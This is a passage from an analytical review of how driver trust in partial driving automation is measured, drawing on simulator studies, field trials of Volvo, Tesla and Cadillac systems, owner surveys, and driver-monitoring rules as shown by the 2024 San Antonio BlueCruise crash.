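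To measure specificity, a researcher has to break the counts down further. Suppose six of the ten dangerous situations involved stopped cars and four involved faded lane markings. If Driver A relied on the car in all six situations with stopped cars but only two with faded markings, A has some doubts about the steering and none about the braking. This breakdown measures functional specificity, and it shows that A needs to learn about stopped cars rather than automation in general. Measuring temporal specificity requires times as well as counts. One driver might move a foot to the brake when the van ahead begins to swerve, and another a second after the stopped car appears. Both belong in the same cell of the table, though only the first may be able to stop.

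The table covers steering and braking only, so a study of Level 2 drivers has to score watching separately.

### When measures disagree

If trust questionnaires and behaviour measured the same thing, their results should usually agree. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), by Petkac, Sato and colleagues, compared the two in a simulator with 25 licensed drivers. The simulated car drove identically for everyone, and only the instructions differed. The researchers told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brakes and their attention on the road, and the Level 3 group to be ready to take over if the system asked.

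Each driver went through eight near-misses at intersections and motorway merges, some with a blocked view. An experimenter drove the conflicting vehicle from a linked simulator. The researchers scored drivers' hand positions from video at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it. Scores ranged from 1, for both hands resting off the wheel, to 5, for at least one hand at the top. Earlier work had found that drivers who reported less trust held the wheel higher, so Petkac and colleagues took a high score to mean low trust. Drivers also filled in Jian's questionnaire and a second one, adapted by Chancey and colleagues, about the automation's performance, process and purpose.

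| Measure | Level 2 group | Level 3 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position (higher is read as less trust) | 3.60 | 2.45 | Significant, p = 0.007 |
| Jian questionnaire | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| Chancey questionnaire | 6.88 | 8.53 | Not significant, p = 0.19 |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour can capture aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. They suggest that drivers' memory of how they had felt may have faded before they answered, but acknowledge having no direct evidence for this.

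A much simpler explanation is that the difference in hand position may reflect only obedience, since the Level 2 group was told to hold the wheel and the Level 3 group was not. Petkac and colleagues warn about compliance, but in connection with the Level 3 group's instruction to respond to requests. The Level 2 group's instruction is the bigger problem because it prescribed the behavior being measured.

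The questionnaire results may also be more consistent with the hand positions than the p-values suggest. The Level 3 group scored higher on the Chancey questionnaire and kept their hands lower, and both results suggest greater trust. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap in scores is roughly half a standard deviation, which is far from negligible. A real difference of that size would usually not reach statistical significance in an experiment with 25 people.

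Correlations within each group are a better test, because everyone in a group had the same instructions. Only one was significant. In the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher (r = −0.65, p = 0.02), the opposite of what we would expect if a higher grip indicated more distrust. This may be a fluke, as one significant result among several tests often is. The groups were also small, with about a dozen people each, so only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 could have reached significance. Still, the experiment gives little reason to treat hand position as a measure of trust.

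Drivers' hands moved up slightly as the alert approached, which Petkac and colleagues interpret as a progressive loss of trust. The change accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in hand position. Its reported p-value of 0.03 also appears to omit the correction the researchers say they applied, which would raise it to about 0.08. A driver who sees a car pulling out may also reach for the wheel because of that car, regardless of how much they trust the automation.

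Petkac and colleagues think the two questionnaires capture only weakly related aspects of trust, although previous studies found that each has high internal consistency (0.94 and 0.97, where the maximum is 1). High internal consistency means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with similar ones, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure.

A second disagreement is between drivers' ratings of their own awareness and their reactions to hazards. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney had people travel about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated and non-automated modes, and rate how well they grasped what was happening around them (their situation awareness). *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that people rated their awareness higher with automation than when driving themselves,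 but travelled farther before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

This disagreement is more worrying than Petkac's because a driver who feels more alert while reacting later is in more danger but has no reason to change anything. Downes does not give the number of participants or the extra distance, so the size of the effect is unclear. The lead researcher, George Nasser, says that drivers pay less attention as their trust in the car grows, but the reported results cover awareness and reactions, not trust.

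Drivers using automation may also react late because they see the pedestrian just as early as in manual driving but wait for the car to brake. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, found that most drivers responded early to hazards when driving manually and became more reactive under Level 2 automation. Drivers who see a hazard and wait are relying on the car and need to know what it can't do, while those who don't see it are inattentive and need to watch the road. Reaction distance alone can't distinguish these two groups, but eye tracking can at least show whether a driver looked at the pedestrian before reacting.

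### Recording trust, capability and behaviour together

*Trust in automated vehicles* asks researchers who study calibration to state how they measured trust in relation to the automation's performance, how they link trust to reliance, how they accounted for experience and drivers' sense of control, and how they define a situation. For a Level 2 car, a study that met these demands would record the following for each situation:

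- **Capability:** whether the system would have coped without help, established from its design limits or from repeated runs with nobody intervening.
- **Expectation:** the driver's forecast, before the event, of how often the car would handle such a situation.
- **Trust:** a short situational rating, with a full questionnaire before and after the drive.
- **Watching:** where the driver looked, and whether that included the hazard.
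- **Action:** when the driver moved a hand or foot, and when the driver braked or steered.
- **Noticing:** whether the driver could afterwards say what the car had done wrong.

With all six measures, a researcher could tell apart drivers whom any single measure would group together. For example, three drivers who hit the stopped car would all show late reactions in a log of braking times. The first predicted that the cruise control would brake, saw the car in good time and waited. The second predicted the same but was looking at a phone. The third knew that the cruise control would not brake but was also looking at a phone. The first two over-trusted the system, while the third was complacent or distracted despite an accurate expectation.

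Everyone in such a study would need the same instructions about hands, eyes and phones, or the researchers would repeat the problem in Petkac and colleagues' experiment. Some of the failures would have to come without warning, as they do at Level 2. The questions could also change behaviour, since a driver just asked about stopped cars will start looking for them. To check for this, researchers could question some participants only at the end and compare how they watch the road with how the others do.

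The study would also need enough failures. Driver A relied on the car in eight of ten dangerous situations, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take around 60 dangerous situations, and more if many of them came from the same few drivers. If the car copes with 90 percent of situations, researchers would have to stage about 600 in all. They could save time by making failures more common, but drivers would soon learn to expect them, and the study would then measure how people supervise a less reliable car.

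## Measuring distraction on public roads

Researchers can stage failures in a simulator, but to learn what drivers do on an ordinary commute, they lend people a car fitted with cameras and film them for weeks. Much of this work comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), some of it with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body. The studies mostly record behaviour, so they measure reliance, particularly how much drivers leave the watching to the car.

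### Four measures of distraction

An off-road glance begins when a driver's eyes start moving towards something other than the road and ends when they leave that object. Researchers report both the share of time drivers spend on such glances and how long each glance lasts, because the same share can come from many short glances or a few long ones. Suppose that in one minute one driver looks down twelve times for a second each and another looks down twice for six seconds each. Both look away 20 percent of the time, but at 70 mph the first travels 31 metres during each glance and the second travels 188. A common cut-off for a long glance is two seconds.

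Secondary tasks are things people do at the wheel besides driving. Researchers use the term "visual-manual" for tasks that need the eyes and a hand, such as texting, eating or reaching for a bag. The category can also include just holding a phone, although a driver can do that and still look ahead.

Driving with both hands off the wheel is misuse of a system that requires drivers to hold the wheel, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist, but normal use of BlueCruise in its hands-free mode.

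Alerts per 1,000 miles is the average number of times the car reminds the driver to pay attention in every 1,000 miles driven with the automation on. The car records every alert, so nobody has to look for them on video. But the rate depends on the carmaker's sensors and time limits as well as on the driver. The same person would set off more alerts in a car that waits five seconds before alerting than in one that waits thirty.

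### From video to odds ratios

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest report on the Volvo trials. Trained analysts watched overhead film of drivers and marked every behaviour that lasted at least half a second. The researchers kept one data point per second, and only from driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. They discarded film too dark to judge.

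People make mistakes when they code video. IIHS announced the first results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), then found coding errors in the Volvo video and had all of it recoded. In the corrected results, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, rather than more than twice as likely, as first reported. The researchers also dropped ten people who had driven a Range Rover, because that video had not gone through the same checks.

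Some behaviour is hard to classify even on clear video. One Volvo driver kept both hands off the wheel for more than 20 seconds at a time with lane centering off, and a closer look showed the driver was steering with a leg. The analysts counted this as steering when they could see it, but dark trousers in a dark cabin often made it hard to tell.

The share of time drivers spend distracted is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people also eat and use phones in cars with no automation. Reagan and colleagues therefore compared each group's driving with Pilot Assist to the same people's manual driving. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of eating while driving, but not for differences between roads. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and if they choose empty stretches of road, the lack of traffic may explain some of the extra distraction.

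The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. One group of Volvo drivers spent 31.8 percent of the time on visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 15.2 percent in manual driving. The odds are 31.8 to 68.2 (0.47) with Pilot Assist and 15.2 to 84.8 (0.18) without it, and 0.47 divided by 0.18 is about 2.6. Reagan and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for many data points coming from the same driver, gives 2.25. Reading an odds ratio as "times as often" overstates the difference when a behaviour is common, and here the share of time roughly doubled.

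### A month with Pilot Assist

Between November 2016 and May 2019, 29 people from the Boston area each borrowed one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. After about 90 minutes of training, they used the car as they would their own. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control alone, or use Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering. Ten people drove before Volvo updated the software (group A), ten after a first update (group B) and nine after a second (group C). An earlier paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), covered only group A. It counted only using electronics and taking both hands off the wheel as disengagement, while the 2024 analysis also counted tasks such as eating and grooming.

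Visual-manual tasks took up the following shares of driving time:

| Mode and period | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Cruise control, weeks 1–2 | 7.6% | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| Cruise control, weeks 3–4 | 9.8% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |

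The odds ratios for the same tasks are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Where an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |
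| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Cruise control against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.73 (0.58–0.92) | 1.00 (0.51–1.95) | 1.23 (1.11–1.37) |
| Cruise control against manual, weeks 3–4 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 2.01 (1.62–2.50) | 0.92 (0.58–1.47) |
| Cruise control, weeks 3–4 against 1–2 | 1.15 (0.90–1.46) | 1.75 (0.91–3.37) | 1.15 (0.64–2.04) |
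| Manual, weeks 3–4 against 1–2 | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and spent less time on other activities when driving with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second two-week period, their share of distracted time had more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Distraction showed no consistent pattern with cruise control alone.

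Reagan and colleagues attribute the change in groups A and B to drivers relaxing once they had used the system enough to trust it. That is plausible, but they do not compare the video with any measure of the drivers' trust. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, which trust in Pilot Assist can't explain. Those drivers may have been getting used to a borrowed car.

Some of these ratios are based on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and the ten in group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7 percent is therefore about nine minutes of video, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. These episodes averaged 22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 59 seconds, so one or two long episodes could account for much of the result.

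Use of Pilot Assist also fell in every group between the two halves of the month, from 2.4 hours to 0.6 in group B. If the more careful drivers gave it up, the share of distracted time would rise even if no driver had become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who tried the system cautiously and then abandoned it probably made the pattern stronger.

Weighting the two halves by hours gives a rather different picture of the whole month:

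| Share of time on visual-manual tasks, all four weeks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 14.3% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Pilot Assist | 10.7% | 10.9% | 32.4% |

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS's summary of the research, states that all three groups did such tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the full month, only group C did. The other two groups did so in the second fortnight, though group A's difference could be due to chance.

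Hands-off driving also showed large ratios but small amounts of time. In group A, time with both hands off the wheel under Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent, which is still less than four minutes per hour. The odds ratio compared with manual driving rose from 3.78 to 17.4 (interval 3.44 to 87.9). Group C's ratios were 11.3 and 8.44, and group B almost never took both hands off. IIHS's corrected announcement states that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the beginning, but in the 2024 analysis, 17.4 is the comparison with manual driving, and the ratio between the two halves of the month is 9.55.

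### What was different about group C

The nine people in Group C provided 25.9 of the 31.5 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, so it matters a great deal why they behaved as they did. At least three things had changed by the time they took part.

The software changed twice. After the first update, in June 2017, lane centering stayed on through curves and past exits where it had previously switched off. The second, in July 2018, made the reminder to hold the wheel more noticeable. Drivers might look away more when the steering works better, but the stronger reminder should make them less likely to let go of the wheel.

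The researchers had also recruited group C differently. Groups A and B were people who commuted five days a week with at least half an hour of motorway each way, whereas group C only had to drive at least 100 miles of motorway a week. Group C ended up driving more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups, on the roads where Pilot Assist works best.

The groups were also briefed differently. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limitations and where it was designed to work. Group C heard about its potential benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it before they tried it. This difference is especially important for research on trust because it could have raised drivers' expectations before they had any experience with the system, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other differences between the groups. In IIHS's summary, Reagan declines to attribute the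 differences in behavior to the software. The published paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on suitable roads may explain why group C was distracted so early.

Across all modes, drivers in group C held a phone for 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent in group A and 0.8 percent in group B, but they typed on it or otherwise manipulated it for only 0.5 percent of the time. With Pilot Assist on, manipulation stayed below 1 percent. They may have been talking with the phone in one hand or waiting for a message. The study did not code where drivers were looking, so the third of the time that group C spent on visual-manual tasks cannot be taken as time spent looking away from the road.

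Group A shows the opposite. In the last two weeks, its members manipulated a phone for 6.3 percent of their time driving with Pilot Assist, compared with 1.7 percent when driving manually. The 6.3 percent is much smaller than group C's total, but earlier research links manipulating a phone to a higher risk of crashing.

### Why fewer escalations did not mean more attention

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, used alerts to find moments when drivers might be inattentive. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car inferred attention only from steering wheel movement, since Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera for this. Its first reminder was a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the alert escalated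 to warning tones. Finally, the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 stopped at the first reminder. The rates below are estimates from a model that allows for differences between drivers:

| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (number) |
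|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, first reminders had risen by 26 percent, an increase of 69 per 1,000 miles. Escalations had fallen by 64 percent, a drop of fewer than three per 1,000 miles. The decline in lockouts mostly reflects one driver, who had 12 of the 16.

Video from around the alerts suggests that drivers became less attentive, although the escalations alone might suggest that they had learned to pay attention. Mueller and colleagues examined each alert together with the ten seconds before and after it. Around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent looking off the road (not counting the central screen) and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers also took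 their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after the alert stopped.

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. An invented example shows how this can reduce escalations while increasing distraction. In week 1, a driver reads a phone twice, for 40 seconds each time, and ignores the first reminder both times, setting off two escalations. In week 4, the same driver reads ten times, for 12 seconds each time, and ends each session by nudging the wheel when the blue light flashes. The driver now gets ten first reminders and no escalations, but total reading time has risen from 80 seconds to 120.

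The second pattern could still be safer, because longer lapses carry more risk than short ones. IIHS makes this point but adds that short lapses may at some point become so frequent that the attention between them does little to help.

An alert doesn't prove that the driver was distracted. In 52 percent of the first reminders where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. The reminder also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. They spent 77 percent of the time looking at the road, mirrors and windows before it appeared, and 56 percent while it was showing.

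The Volvo trials partly fill two gaps in the trial by Mueller and colleagues, who analysed only the periods around alerts and so can't say whether drivers were more distracted over whole trips. They also didn't compare the results with manual driving. Some of their film was unusable because sunglasses, darkness and other problems hid the drivers' eyes in about a third of the first reminders and more than half of the escalated ones.

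### Where drivers look when the automation is on

Unlike drivers of borrowed cars, owners have had time to form habits. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways to see whether drivers' attention fades the longer Autopilot has been on. Owners looked down and at the central screen more as soon as they switched Autopilot on, rather than gradually, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. They kept this up until shortly before they took over again.

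An instant change at the press of a button is compatible with the Volvo results, even though Groups A and B took weeks to become distracted. A driver may need a month to decide that Pilot Assist can be left alone for a while, and then act on that decision every time it comes on.

A related study by Morando and colleagues, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), examined 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off themselves. With Autopilot on, 22 percent of glances down or at the central screen that were unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds. ScienceAlert reports 4 percent with it off. Drivers did not make up for the long glances by looking at the road for longer in between. Drivers who are about to take over may already be paying more attention than usual, which would make 22 percent too low for Autopilot driving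 in general.

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, studied drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. In their first session, they paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks of use they paid less, but only on the simpler of the motorways tested. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed no sign that the automation had reduced their workload or engagement.

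Field data on hands-free systems come from Gershon, Mehler and Reimer's *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*. Fourteen people each drove a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month, between April 2018 and May 2019. Together they covered 5,514 miles with the system on. Super Cruise tracked their head position with a camera, and they had both hands off the wheel more than 75 percent of the time.

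The researchers examined 187 occasions on which Super Cruise handed control back to the driver. In the five seconds before each handover, drivers directed 83 percent of their glances at the road and only about 5 percent down or at the central screen. These figures cannot safely be compared with the Tesla figures, which may look worse, because Gershon and colleagues counted mirrors separately from the road, Mueller and colleagues did not, and the two studies sampled different moments.

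After Super Cruise asked drivers to take over, those with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The share of glances at the road also fell to 68 percent straight after the request, as drivers checked the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened. The cars were 2018 models. Because the drivers were responding to a request, these times don't show how quickly they would notice trouble unprompted.

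### Owners' accounts and videos of sleeping drivers

Film of drivers doesn't show what they believe. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, around 200 for each of three systems. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

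Of all the evidence in this section, these answers come closest to measuring over-trust, because none of the three systems can drive a car unsupervised. They still measure drivers' comfort rather than what drivers expect the car to do in a given situation. The gap between ProPILOT and the other two systems may also partly reflect differences in owners and advertising. Super Cruise owners were mostly men over 50, Autopilot owners were mostly men and tended to be younger, and ProPILOT owners were more evenly divided by sex and age. The makers had also advertised the systems very differently.

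Owners' memories of what their cars had done were not fully reliable either. About 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not come back on, but some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout.

Interviews can reveal motives that a questionnaire misses. Nordhoff and colleagues held 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and an earlier version of Full Self-Driving. According to the summary in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), participants said that the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get round or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system where it was unsafe because they were inexperienced or did not know its limits. Clearer instructions could help only the second group, and interviews with volunteers can't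 establish how many drivers belong to each.

In September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. People had posted 17 of the videos that year, according to his office in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

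The videos suggest that drivers can fall asleep in a moving Tesla without the car stopping at once, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require the number of drivers who fell asleep, filmed or not, and the total miles driven with the system on. In his letter, Krishnamoorthi asks the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, how many incidents of inattention or drowsiness it has identified in crashes. A clip may not even show which system was on. Carscoops could not tell whether a Model X in one such video was running Full Self-Driving or Autopilot.

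Videos also can't show whether automation makes drivers more likely to fall asleep. Someone who nods off in an ordinary car usually leaves the lane within seconds, before another motorist can film them. When automation keeps the car in its lane, witnesses have time to film, so most videos of sleeping drivers would show cars using automation even if their drivers were no more likely to fall asleep.

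Tired people may also be more likely to switch the automation on. Eric Secrist, a full-time Uber driver, told Cowboy State Daily that he had accidentally dozed off on long drives home with Full Self-Driving on (*Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, 2026). Krishnamoorthi's letter objects to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly shows to drivers its cars have identified as drowsy. If drivers follow that advice, exhausted people will be overrepresented among the system's users.

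### Whether distraction proves over-trust

A driver who dozes off after a long shift has not necessarily decided that the car can manage alone, and neither has one who uses a phone or eats. Group C in the Volvo trials spent 17.0 percent of its manual driving on visual-manual tasks, with no lane centering or cruise control to trust. With Pilot Assist on, the figure was 32.4 percent, so trust in the system could account for at most the additional 15 points. The journal paper on the IIHS survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, also notes that distraction is common without automation.

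Boredom could explain part of those 15 points. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for people in automated cars, cites a review by Cunningham and Regan that gives three reasons drivers turn to other tasks: their new supervisory job is passive, it is monotonous, and they are bored. Mueller and colleagues add that some people use their smartphones almost compulsively, out of habit, and that lane centering frees a hand for the phone.

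Drivers may also be making a trade-off. In the IIHS survey, some owners considered certain activities unsafe with the automation off but safe with it on. They could be partly right, since the car stays in its lane while the driver is busy with something else. Reagan and colleagues write that eating or using a phone should be safer with lane centering and cruise control than without them, all else being equal, although nobody has yet demonstrated this.

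A driver who judges the risk correctly can still misuse the automation. Suppose a driver correctly believes that a five-second look at a message carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing something the car can't handle. The driver's trust is well calibrated. With one such look a day, the chance of missing something at least once in ten years is about 3.6 percent. The driver might accept that risk, although it also falls on other people.

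Deliberate rule-breaking does not necessarily indicate over-trust either. According to Krishnamoorthi's office, some Tesla drivers told NBC News that they had evaded the cabin camera by using sunglasses or covering it. They evidently knew that the car required their attention, but they may have believed that it didn't need it, which would be over-trust, or they may have known the risk and taken it.

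Limited evidence suggests that drivers are selective about when they look away. Strayer and colleagues' participants became less attentive only on the simpler motorway, and the owners in Morando's study changed their behaviour as they prepared to take over. Drivers who over-trusted the system in general would probably be inattentive everywhere. But drivers who look away only on easy roads may still not know the system's limits, because the Mach-E can fail to respond to a stopped car even on a straight, dry, well-marked motorway.

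## Driver monitoring and attention reminders

Carmakers try to keep drivers' eyes on the road with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to judge whether a driver is attentive and issue alerts. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, says the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering, but more distraction. The article presents monitoring as the remedy. How well monitoring works depends on details few drivers know, such as how long a look at the road must last before the system counts it.

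### From sensor to consequence

A driver monitoring system uses a sensor to measure something about the driver, then applies a rule to that measurement to class the driver as attentive or inattentive. It alerts an inattentive driver and gives stronger alerts if the driver ignores the first. Some cars then slow down, and some also stop the driver from using the automation again on that trip.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
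|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | A hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and where the driver is looking |
| Touch | Contact between hand and wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera | Direction of the eyes or head | Anything outside its view, and whether the driver is thinking about the road |

Torque on the steering wheel is poor evidence of attention. In the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, but the NTSB found that the car detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The driver may have held the wheel for longer without moving it, as people in the Tesla alert trial often did. Drivers can also cheat, so testers following IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel to see whether the car can be fooled.

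A camera gives more direct evidence. Ford's software sorts the driver's gaze into zones, including the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel, the side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive, so a look through a side window starts the same timer as a look at a phone. Ford's separate drowsiness detection relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering, which is when a tired driver has least to do.

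In the 2022 Mach-E, the alerts escalate as follows:

1. After five seconds of continuous looking away, a warning appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if the lines are not visible.

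IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets looser time limits. A car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind or start to slow down within 20 seconds, and must start to slow down within 35. It should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. At 70 mph, a car covers 313 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. These limits could save a driver who has fainted on a clear road, but not one who is reading a message with a stopped car 200 metres ahead.

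Stopping the car is also risky because it becomes an obstacle to traffic behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Tesla Model 3s that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla blacked out the crash narratives in its reports to the US regulator, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because their drivers had ignored alerts.

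### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither its driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

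The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Mach-E's driver had a clear view of the Honda's location for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

The Mach-E's driver was 44, had bought the car new and had almost 12,000 miles on it. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for either five or eight seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 65 metres, so he could have stopped easily if he had looked up and kept his eyes on the road.

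The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long | Ford's five-second timer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

The driver looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one. Ford's timer restarts whenever the system detects the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds, so it never passed 1.6 seconds, and an alert requires 5. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the car's last 167 metres.

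Under the rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 seconds would never get an alert, despite watching the road only 4 percent of the time.

Such short glances are often too brief to notice something unexpected. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people needed less than half a second of video to spot most hazards when half of the clips contained one. In a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, where only 1 percent of clips contained a hazard, people who saw the scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is rarer still. If trust in the automation makes drivers expect even fewer hazards, they may also notice fewer when they look up, though neither study tested this.

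The length of each look away also matters. In another study the NTSB cites, Horrey and Wickens had people drive a simulator manually and gave them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a hazard that appeared when they looked up. After looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After looking for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and nobody crashed. Each of the San Antonio driver's three looks at the screen was under the two-second maximum for a single look that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends to companies designing in-car devices.

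### Adding up the glances

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, also considers the total time a driver looks away. The NTSB summarises its October 2025 requirements, which a car must meet to get top marks for monitoring, and compares them with the 2022 Mach-E:

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No rule | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
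| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

If a driver keeps repeating the San Antonio pattern, the total time looking away reaches 10 seconds after 12.4 seconds of driving, and no look at the road is long enough to reset that total. Under Ford's rule, the same driver could repeat the pattern indefinitely.

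It is less certain that Euro NCAP's rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the final four seconds to the two earlier looks away that set off alerts, which lasted five or eight seconds each. But the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so all but one second of the look that caused it falls outside the 30-second window. The records therefore show only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within the window, though the driver may also have looked away at times they did not capture.

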